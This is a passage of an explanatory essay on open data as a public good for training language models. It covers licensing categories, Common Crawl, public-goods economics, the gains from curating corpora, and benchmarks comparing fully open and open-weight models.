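# Open data as a public good for training AI models and sharing context

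## What is open data, and in what sense is it a public good?

Open data is data that anyone may obtain, use, change and share for any purpose. Census tables, genome sequences, maps and encyclopedia articles can qualify, and campaigns to release such data began before large language models existed. Open Knowledge's *History* of its Open Definition, the usual standard for the term, dates version 1.0 to July 2006 and version 2.1 to November 2015. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Supporters of open data for AI often use the two terms together, because developers build language models from text that millions of other people wrote. The economic definition fits a finished dataset well, but it is a poor fit for the work of making the dataset and keeping it up to date.

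### How a language model uses data

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a corpus, a large collection of text assembled for study or training. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. After billions of these corrections, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar, fact and programming, along with the errors and prejudices in the text.

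*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens of training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports training the model on 300 billion tokens. Meta used about 1.4 trillion for the first model in its Llama series, according to *LLaMA* (2023). Developers also decide how often to use each source in training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on English Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but on less than half of its web text, because it judged Wikipedia to be of higher quality.

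Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. Developers show the model example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and set it tasks that a program or a person can grade. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, says that post-training needs tasks as its raw material, rather than the documents used in pretraining. A task has an environment to act in, a goal, some tools and a way of grading the result. Libraries and websites have long stored documents in bulk, but hardly anyone outside software engineering has stored tasks in a form that a machine could attempt again. The familiar claim that language models grew out of open data therefore applies mostly to pretraining.

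### Four things that people call open

Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition* sets the strictest test: open data can be "freely used, modified, and shared by anyone for any purpose". A licence may add only conditions that preserve provenance and openness, such as crediting the author or passing the work on under the same terms. Open Knowledge's *Open Definition Development*, the working draft of the standard, requires that people can get the whole work for no more than a reasonable one-time copying cost, in a form that a computer can process and a format that free software can open. The licence must be irrevocable, allow resale and permit use in any field, so a dataset marked "non-commercial use only" is not open, even if the download is free.

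Much of what people call open data would also fail. Publicly available data is data that anyone can read online, whether or not its owner has licensed reuse. The main example is the web archive Common Crawl, which holds billions of ordinary pages, most of whose writers never granted a licence. Developers' descriptions can obscure the difference between public access and permission to reuse. *LLaMA* describes Books3, a set of books inside a corpus called the Pile, as part of a publicly available dataset. EleutherAI, the research group that Biderman runs, released the Pile, yet Biderman's *Building Public Data for LLMs* puts it in the proprietary category, meaning that users would need specific permission.

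Openly licensed text does pass the test. It is either in the public domain or under a licence, such as CC BY (credit the author) or CC BY-SA (credit the author and keep the same licence), that permits any use. EleutherAI and its partners built the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text, entirely from such sources. The work took more than 20 researchers over two years, largely because people had to check licences by hand.

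Developers also publish training corpora, which they have cleaned and packaged for others to download. One example is Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its open licence covers only the collection as an arrangement of documents and gives no rights over the documents themselves. Biderman counts three of Dolma's four main components as proprietary. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, report that many people take Dolma to be openly licensed because of its collection licence. Conversely, Harvard's Institutional Books contains only public-domain books, but its collection licence restricts their use. Baack and colleagues also distinguish datasets that people can download from those they can only rebuild. For example, Google first released its corpus C4 as code and instructions for constructing the text, without the text itself.

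A governed data commons is a shared resource with rules made by or for the people who contribute to it and use it. Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings that anyone can download, is one example. UK Biobank, which restricts access to its biomedical data, is another. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, count both as commons, so a commons need not be open. An open dataset also doesn't need a community in charge of it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction, drawing on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that shared pastures end in ruin assumed a pasture with no rules. Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities with defined membership had managed for centuries under their own rules.

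The categories overlap. Tarkowski and Warso consider Dolma to follow commons principles even though much of its content is not openly available. The same dataset can therefore be described as proprietary, published or commons-governed, depending on which feature a writer has in mind.

A similar distinction applies to models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, even if its developer discloses nothing about the training data. A fully open model also comes with its training code and all or most of its training data. Biderman credits EleutherAI's Pythia models with setting that standard. The difference matters for research because someone with only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot see what data it was trained on. Meta offers the weights of many Llama models for download, and it described the training data for the first of them in some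 detail. But by 2025, according to Baack and colleagues, outsiders knew little about the datasets behind the company's current models.

### Common Crawl

Much of the text in early language models came through Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web archive that only search companies had. In 2003, Google had bought an advertising software company that Elbaz co-founded, and he then worked at Google until 2007. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) recounts from published interviews that he left out of concern that Google's data would give it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl's crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, has been collecting since 2008. Common Crawl now puts the archive at more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), and its October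 2026 release added 2.16 billion pages.

Baack found that for most of Common Crawl's history, the majority of its users were researchers from various fields, and the archive was never intended for training AI. It isn't a complete or representative copy of the internet, because the crawler favours pages that many links lead to, skips sites whose owners have posted an opt-out, and cannot get behind a login, which leaves out a lot of social media. The archive also contains navigation menus, duplicates, pornography and hate speech, so developers filter it heavily before training. For GPT-3, OpenAI started from 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%.

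Hall puts Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's data at about 60%, while Baack and Common Crawl itself put it at more than 80%. Both figures come from the same table in OpenAI's paper. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 410 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens OpenAI collected, or 82%. But OpenAI sampled this text less often than its size would imply, so it made up only 60% of what GPT-3 trained on, which is the better measure of what the model learned from.

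Like GPT-3, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive, according to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites. Several of the largest companies have since built their own crawlers. Most developers of fully open models have not, and Hall reports that the digital commons, including Common Crawl, still supplies the vast majority of their pretraining data.

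### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, as with a fenced field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the rivalry test to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson and the excludability test to Richard Musgrave in 1959. Combining the two tests gives four kinds of good, and making and sharing data involves all four.

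| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a volunteer's time | Club good: a licensed archive |
| **Hard to exclude** | Common-pool resource: a crawled server's bandwidth | Public good: a downloaded open dataset |

Samuelson expressed non-rivalry as an equation in a 1955 follow-up paper, which Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* quotes. If two people share a quantity X of bread, their portions add up to the total: X₁ + X₂ = X. With a public good, each person has all of it: X₁ = X and X₂ = X. Two laboratories can each download all 8 terabytes of the Common Pile and leave it complete for the next. It is also hard to exclude anyone, because the licences are irrevocable and anyone with a copy may pass it on.

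A newspaper's archive is non-rival. Ten companies could train on the same back issues without wearing them out, but the publisher can refuse access to anyone who does not pay. Bandwidth is rival, because a web server can answer only so many requests per second, and a crawler that sends thousands slows the site down for its readers. The owner can ask crawlers to keep away, though their operators may ignore the request. Common Crawl limits how fast it sends requests to any one server, and a common-pool resource depends on this kind of restraint. Volunteers' time is also rival. An hour spent correcting a Wikipedia article can't be spent on anything else, and volunteers can stop at any time.

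A copy of an open dataset is a public good, but the resources that produce and sustain it mostly are not. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, points out that copying a dataset does not diminish it, while curating, documenting and hosting it and defending its licence all use up labour and money. According to *Financing Common Crawl*, when Common Crawl first distributed data in 2011, it did so on a requester-pays basis, so downloaders covered the cost of transfer. Today users pay nothing because Amazon hosts the archive for free and a family foundation provides most of the funding. About 18 people do the work.

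Keeping open data current may be the hardest part of sustaining it. GPT-3's web text ended in 2019. Those files have not degraded, but they contain nothing about the pandemic or later events. New data requires people to keep writing in public and sites to keep allowing crawlers.

Goods can also move between the categories in the table. Radio broadcasts were a textbook public good until technology made it practical to exclude listeners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Similarly, a discussion forum that puts its pages behind a login restricts access to its future posts, though the old ones remain in archives. Open data is a blend rather than a pure public good, and Samuelson accepted that pure cases are rare. In a reply to critics quoted in Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, he described his model as a polar case and conceded that most real government services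 are blends.

The table also leaves out competition. A company may want a dataset because its competitors do not have it, and sharing the dataset would destroy that advantage even though the text would stay intact. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) observes that AI companies all reuse the same basic training sets from public data, even as they spend more and more on proprietary data. One plausible reading is that shared data gives every company the same baseline, and companies pay for data that might give them an advantage over the others. If so, a company could value a shared corpus far less than the corpus's contribution to the quality of its models would suggest.

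### When a shared corpus is worth its cost

Samuelson's condition says when a public good is worth providing. For bread, one compares the cost of a loaf with its value to the person who will eat it. A public good serves all its users at once, so their benefits have to be added together. If user i gains bᵢ and the good costs c, it is worth providing when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≥ c.

When the amount of a public good can vary, society should keep adding to it as long as the users' marginal benefits (what each of them gains from one more unit) add up to at least the marginal cost of that unit.

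Suppose a corpus costs 10 million dollars to build, and 50 laboratories would each gain 1 million from having it. Together they would gain 50 million, which is 40 million more than the cost. But a laboratory that built it alone would lose 9 million, so none of them builds it. Now suppose the corpus exists and someone proposes adding a new language for 300,000 dollars. The addition is worth making if each laboratory values it at 10,000, for a total of 500,000, but not if each values it at 4,000, for a total of 200,000.

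The laboratories could split the cost. If each of the 50 pays 200,000 dollars, each gains 800,000 dollars. But a laboratory that doesn't pay while the other 49 do gets the same corpus for free and gains the full million. This is the free-rider problem, and if enough laboratories reason this way, the corpus never gets built. Laboratories also have a motive to understate what the data is worth to them, which makes it hard for a government or a foundation to find out whether the condition holds.

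Free riding is not inevitable here, though. The laboratories could each pledge 200,000, with the pledges binding only if the total reaches 10 million. Once all had pledged, none would gain by withdrawing, because that would end the project and cost the laboratory that withdrew 800,000. But no laboratory gains by pledging alone either, so it's possible that none will pledge. In a typical experiment reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Purely self-interested players would contribute nothing, but players actually contribute 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. Contributions fall in later rounds, although talking face to face raises them. The players were mostly students with small stakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to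 what companies would do.

A market can also solve part of the problem by restricting access to those who pay, which makes the corpus a club good. A vendor could build it for $10 million, charge each laboratory $500,000, and collect $25 million. But anyone who values the corpus at less than the fee would go without it. A university group that would gain $20,000 from it would be excluded, even though giving the group a copy would cost almost nothing. James Buchanan's chapter in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* treats it as part of the standard definition that another user of an existing pure public good adds no cost, so excluding anyone is inefficient. The case for open data is therefore stronger where many small users would benefit than where a few rich ones would.

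Not every open dataset needs a collective effort. A laboratory that valued the corpus at 12 million dollars would build it alone and might release it afterwards. A single donor can also fund a dataset, and Common Crawl exists largely because Elbaz was willing to pay for it. The theory predicts that a society that relies on such laboratories and donors will get less open data than would be worth having, and will not know in advance which data it will get.

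The case for open data in AI rests on four claims: open data improves models, it helps people and AI systems coordinate, it makes AI safer, and too little of it will exist without collective action. The arithmetic above concerns only the last claim. The million-dollar benefit to each laboratory was an assumption, and whether the actual benefits are that large depends on the first three claims.

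## How much does better shared data improve a model?

A shared corpus is worth paying for if it improves a laboratory's models or makes equally good ones cheaper to train. For small models, changing only the training text can cut the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed to reach a given score by a factor of roughly 6 to 12. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the largest models, and much of the recent progress in closed models came from work done after pretraining. Most of the corpora behind these results are shared but not strictly open, because they consist mainly of unlicensed web pages; the Common Pile is one exception.

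### The controlled data experiment

To measure how a corpus affects a model, researchers train two models that differ only in their training text. Both have the same architecture (the design of the network), number of parameters, number of training tokens and training settings. If one scores higher on a fixed set of tests, the data is the likely cause. Chance also affects scores a little, so careful experimenters repeat each run from different random starting points.

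One way to express the result is the difference in scores after equal training. The other is an efficiency multiplier. If a model needs 300 billion tokens of an ordinary corpus to reach some score but only 38 billion of a better one, the multiplier is 300/38, or about 7.9. Multipliers tend to look more impressive than score differences because scores rise slowly as training continues.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark, ran the experiment as a competition. Its organisers fixed the training code and supplied 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, and entrants chose which text to keep. The models ranged from 412 million to 7 billion parameters and were scored on 53 tests. With the organisers' own selection, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with published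 data, and its training used 40% less compute. The comparison was not controlled, because another team had trained MAP-Neo in its own way.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released FineWeb the same year. Its staff tested each processing decision by training models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Training on the most heavily filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, raised such a model's MMLU score from 33% to 37% and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

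### From web archive to corpus

FineWeb's builders published how much text survived most stages of their work:

| Stage | Tokens left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, English filter, first quality rules | 36 trillion | – |
| Deduplication within each crawl | 20 trillion | 44% |
| Further quality rules | 15 trillion | 25% |
| Classifier for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 91% |

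Text extraction turns a page's HTML into plain text and tries to drop the menus and advertisements. Ordinary extractors also collapse the indentation that gives Python code its meaning, as Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, their report on the publicly funded German model Soofi S. The model's largest single source of code was an Nvidia corpus of code recovered from web pages with its layout and the surrounding explanation intact.

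A language filter then estimates which language each page is in and discards pages that aren't in the wanted languages. Simple rules remove pages with problems such as many repeated lines or few complete sentences.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which software finds by comparing short runs of words. Removing more duplicates does not always improve a model. When FineWeb's builders removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, only about 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did no better than models trained on the text with its duplicates. In one old crawl, the tenth of the text they kept was worse training material than the nine-tenths they removed. Deduplication may remove good pages because they appear in many crawls, and the pages that have no copies are often spam.

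Of the filtering steps, the quality classifier removes the most text. For FineWeb-Edu, a large model (Llama 3 70B) rated the educational value of 450,000 pages, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the ratings and scored the whole corpus. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (Idahl, 2026) reports that scoring and filtering took about 6,000 GPU (graphics processor) hours, and the whole project about 80,000. A classifier like this applies one definition of good writing to billions of pages, and "educational" is only one of the possible definitions.

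The last step is mixing, in which developers choose the share of each kind of text and how often to repeat it. In the first phase of training Soofi S, 50.3% of the mixture was English web text, 14.6% code and 7.2% German. The team repeated the best tiers of web text between two and six times and left out the middling tiers. It saved its most carefully selected text for a second phase, when each training step changes the model less, and raised the German share to 15.3% in that phase. Because good German text was scarce, the team repeated one collection 8.4 times and added machine translations from English.

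### The successors to FineWeb

A strict filter leaves a small corpus. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are too few for a large model, which may train on 20 or 30 trillion. Repeating the text to make up the difference brings diminishing returns. Developers have since looked for ways to keep the quality without discarding so much text.

To build Nemotron-CC, Nvidia sorted pages into quality tiers and had a language model rewrite many of them, turning good pages into questions and answers and poor ones into cleaner prose. Rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens. Idahl reports that, among models trained on 1 trillion tokens each, the one trained on the full Nemotron-CC corpus scored 53.0 on MMLU and the one trained on the earlier DataComp-LM corpus scored 53.4. Nvidia's corpus was therefore larger but of about the same quality. A model trained on a high-quality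 subset of Nemotron-CC, with 1.1 trillion tokens, scored 5.6 points above the DataComp-LM model.

Other projects collected text from outside ordinary web pages. FinePDFs, which Hugging Face released in 2025, contains about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files. Dolma 3, the Allen Institute for AI's 2025 corpus, draws on a pool of about 9 trillion tokens that includes scientific PDFs. Droste and colleagues used both because PDFs supply books, reports and papers that web crawls tend to miss.

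*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares public corpora over a longer period. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one published model recipe and one public corpus, then trained models on different pairings of recipe and corpus. Every run used the same tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

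The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their figures suggest some overlap. If the gains were fully independent, the 2025 recipe and corpus together would give a 44-fold improvement. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That would make the newer corpus worth a factor of 12 to someone using the 2019 recipe but only about 4 to someone who already has the 2025 recipe. The newer recipe would be worth a factor of 3.7 with the older corpus and about 1.25 with the newer one, so the corpus contributes more in either case.

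These numbers may not hold for large models, for two reasons. A small model has limited capacity, so filtering out junk helps it a lot, while the researchers think a large one may gain more from quantity. And 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, the scale of the largest recent training runs. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than a 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit, but general multiple-choice questions barely test knowledge of subjects like patent law.

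### What a six- to nine-fold gain measures

Idahl, who also worked on Soofi S, goes further in a 2026 position paper. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, the reported gains of 6 to 9 times from data work serve as grounds for spending at least 80% of a project's compute on data. The gains come from quite different kinds of comparison, which the blog version sets out:

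| Project | Reported gain | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 7.9× | Tokens needed to match a baseline: 38 billion against 300 billion |
| BeyondWeb | 7.7× | Training on rewritten web text against a web-text baseline |
| FineWeb2-HQ | about 6× | Training speed with and without a quality filter, in over 20 languages |
| Olmo 3 | about 6× | Tokens used by two finished models from different developers |

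The Olmo 3 figure is the weakest evidence. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B roughly matches Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens, but the two developers also used different training methods. Alibaba had also processed its own data, and Idahl notes that it labelled 30 trillion tokens by educational value and subject. The other three figures come from comparisons closer to controlled experiments, but each depends on how poor the baseline was, and Idahl warns that they may not be directly comparable.

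The step from these multipliers to a budget is a short derivation. Suppose that reaching some target costs C in training compute on ordinary data, and that better data cuts this by a factor of m. Training then costs C/m, so a project can spend up to C − C/m on the data without exceeding the original cost. As a share of the total, that is

1 − 1/m,

or 83% when m is 6 and 89% when m is 9.

This share is the most a project could spend on improving data before it would have done better to spend nothing on it. The best amount is smaller. Idahl estimates the whole FineWeb-Edu effort at about 1.6% of a large training run of 5 million GPU-hours. If spending 1.6% of the budget on data gives a multiplier of 7.9, training with the remaining 98.4% is equivalent to spending almost 7.8 full budgets on training with ordinary data. A project that spent 80% on data would have 20% left for training, and would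 need a multiplier of about 39 to do as well.

The better argument for a large data budget is that filtered text runs out. Replacing it takes a lot of compute. Arcee AI used over a million GPU-hours to generate about 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity models. But unlike a training run, which produces one model, a corpus can serve many projects. If ten laboratories used FineWeb-Edu, its 80,000 GPU-hours would come to 8,000 each. The case for a large data budget is therefore much stronger for laboratories that share the result than for any one of them alone, and this is when the free-rider problem arises.

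### Fully open models against the rest

Droste and colleagues ran Soofi S and 15 other models through the same tests with the same prompts. All were base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. The English and German columns below are averages over many tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and LBPP is a programming test designed to avoid problems that models may have seen in training.

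| Model | Type | English | German | MMLU-Pro | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | Fully open | 77.3 | 85.3 | 51.4 | 31.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 75.8 | 74.7 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 71.1 | 79.4 | 37.5 | 6.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | Open-weight | 76.7 | 80.7 | 51.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 81.3 | 87.6 | 60.3 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Open-weight | 79.0 | 85.1 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
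| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral) | Open-weight | 77.8 | 84.3 | 53.3 | 27.0 |

The best fully open model trails the best open-weight model of similar size by 4 points in English, 2.3 in German and almost 9 on MMLU-Pro. Fully open and open-weight models are not entirely distinct categories, because Nvidia has published many of its Nemotron datasets, and Soofi S relies heavily on them. About 1.3% of the text in the first phase of Soofi S's training came from licensed newspaper archives that the team cannot share.

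Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano in the table come close to a controlled experiment. Soofi S has exactly the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano but different training data, mainly because German was added. It scored 4.6 points higher in German and 0.6 higher in English. The German gain is large enough to credit to the data with some confidence, although separate teams trained the models, so settings and token counts may differ.

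The English gain is too small to rely on, partly because Soofi S's training data included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. The data also included, by mistake, paraphrased questions from the actual GPQA test, a set of graduate-level science problems. Outsiders found them by inspecting the published dataset, and the team withdrew its GPQA scores. On LBPP, the test built to avoid such leaks, Soofi S scored 7 points below Nemotron.

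For the other pairs, compute is the easiest factor to check. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters active for each token. Soofi S activates 3.2 billion parameters per token and trained on 26.7 trillion tokens, which gives about 5 × 10²³ operations. Apertus, a Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴. Apertus used roughly 12 times as much compute but scored 6 points lower in English.

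Data probably accounts for part of that difference. The Apertus team used languages other than English for about 40% of its pretraining data, covered 1,811 languages in all, and removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). An English average doesn't reflect the benefits of most of those choices. But Apertus also has an older, denser architecture, and the table doesn't show how much each factor lowered its score. The same problem affects comparisons between fully open models. Olmo 3 and Marin, a fully open model of the same size from a project led by Percy Liang at Stanford, differ in more than their data. Idahl cites scores of 80.5% for Olmo 3 and 69.1% for Marin on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

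Qwen3.5's lead is even harder to explain because outsiders cannot inspect its corpus. Testing base models removes most, but not all, of the effect of post-training, because developers now mix instructions and worked solutions into pretraining. Such material made up 8.5% of the second phase of Soofi S's pretraining.

Closed models are missing from the table because their developers do not release base versions. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*, published in September 2026, puts the gap between open and closed models at around four months. The open models in that comparison have downloadable weights, but some, including Chinese ones, keep their training data secret, so the gap doesn't measure how far publishing data sets a model back. The article attributes the closed models' lead to compute, proprietary data and feedback from large numbers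 of users, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Rising training costs may widen the gap for fully open models even if their data improves. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that the cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and that fewer and fewer organisations will pay for one and then give it away. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth of the 5 million that Idahl treats as typical of a frontier run.

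### Does public text still matter most?

Some of the best evidence against the importance of public text comes from closed laboratories. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

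Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, but their scores differed more, at 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. Better pretraining text can hardly explain gains between models that predict text equally well. Better tasks and grading might explain them, but very few of those are public.

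Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, that this total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the efficiency. If the advantage comes from private methods, sharing a corpus will not give it to other developers.

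The usual reply is that "algorithmic progress" includes data curation. Researchers generally measure this progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and a better corpus reduces the compute needed just as a better architecture does. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho estimates the gain at about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a tenfold annual gain would compound to a millionfold. Ho doubts that differences between the two models' designs could account for so much, and thinks better data may explain most of it.

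Ho draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that better data has mattered far more than most recent changes to architectures and training algorithms. Millidge allows one major exception, the move to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and notes that this too depends on its datasets. Ho also takes seriously a rival explanation, that a few older inventions, above all the transformer architecture, save more compute in larger models. If so, developers who just build bigger models would appear to be making rapid algorithmic progress.

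Even if the reply is right, it shows only that data matters, not that shared data does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts material bought from human experts as a data improvement, along with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output. A public corpus provides neither. Ho mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. By contrast, the 12-fold gain in the 2019–2025 experiment came from public corpora, so it lowers the cost of a good base model for anyone with enough compute, including the closed laboratories, and gives none of them an advantage over the others.

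Pretraining is also still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured that loss on its own unpublished code, so part of the improvement could come from training on more code similar to it. More compute or a better method could produce the same curve.

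## What is lost by training only on permitted text?

Most of the corpora behind these gains consist of unlicensed web text. A developer that wants permission for its training text can use only openly licensed text, or it can start from ordinary web text and remove sites whose owners have opted out of AI crawling. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, publishes its posts under CC BY-SA but blocks AI crawlers, so it passes the licence rule and fails the opt-out rule. An ordinary blog with no licence and no instructions for crawlers is allowed only under the opt-out rule.

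Removing opted-out sites from training data has barely lowered small models' scores on general tests, though there are signs that it weakens them in medicine. Models trained on openly licensed text have performed about as well as 2023 models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, but there is far too little openly licensed text for a training run of current size.

### The supply of openly licensed text

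Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe how EleutherAI and its partners assembled their 8 terabytes from 30 sources. That figure overstates the usable text, because source code makes up 4.8 terabytes of it and US patents another terabyte. After filtering and deduplication, 1.8 terabytes remained, and more than a third of that was patents. The team trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and used the results to decide how often to repeat each one:

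| Source | Size after filtering (GB) | Passes in a 1-trillion-token run | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 661 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Source code | 260 | 2 | 13% |
| Research papers (peS2o collection) | 183 | 6 | 27% |
| PubMed Central medical articles | 147 | 1 | 4% |
| Stack Exchange | 90 | 6 | 13% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 58 | 6 | 9% |
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 57 | 6 | 9% |

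The web pages took the most checking. The team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons marker, but the marker often applied only to a picture on the page, so people checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those that licensed everything they published. The team also left out sources with unreliable licence labels, and text written by models trained on unlicensed text. That second exclusion rules out most of the rewritten text that Nvidia used to enlarge Nemotron-CC.

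Other openly licensed corpora are smaller or contain less English. Common Corpus holds 7.4 terabytes but covers more languages, so it has much less English. It also lacks full licence records for some documents. KL3M holds 3 terabytes, nearly all of it government documents, because its builders do not accept CC BY-SA. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of German. It argues against web crawls partly on the practical grounds that the origin of a web page is hard to establish and that nobody can ask millions of authors for consent.

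### Matched tests of the Common Pile

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. HellaSwag and PIQA, in the last two columns, test common sense about everyday situations and physical objects.

| Corpus | Openly licensed | Average | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (filtered) | Yes | 40.8 | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
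| Common Corpus | Yes | 37.6 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| Open License Corpus | Yes | 37.3 | 27.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
| KL3M | Yes | 36.2 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| FineWeb | No | 43.7 | 29.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | No | 40.9 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| The Pile | No | 39.6 | 27.8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 66.8 |

The Common Pile beat the other openly licensed corpora on every test. It also had the best MMLU score and tied with FineWeb on ARC, which fits its large share of research papers. But guessing alone would score 25% on MMLU, so a 0.4-point lead at this level means little. The 8-point deficit on HellaSwag is more informative. Scores there depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile contains little of it.

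The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model averaged 54.7 across 11 tests, against 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model of the same size and training budget. The 2-trillion-token model averaged 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2, though DeepSeek's early 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8.

Comma's lead over Llama comes from programming, which two of the 11 tests measure. Without those two, the first Llama leads by 59.9 to 58.9 and Llama 2 by 62.1 to 60.6. Different teams trained these models, so a gap of a point or so means little. Still, it is fair to conclude that models trained on openly licensed text at 2023 budgets lost little general ability.

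Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025, averaged 71.3 on the same 11 tests and scored 77.0 on MMLU, compared with 42.4 for the smaller Comma run. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the gap can't be due to the licence rule alone. It is unclear whether anyone could run a comparable training programme on openly licensed text.

### How far repetition can stretch a corpus

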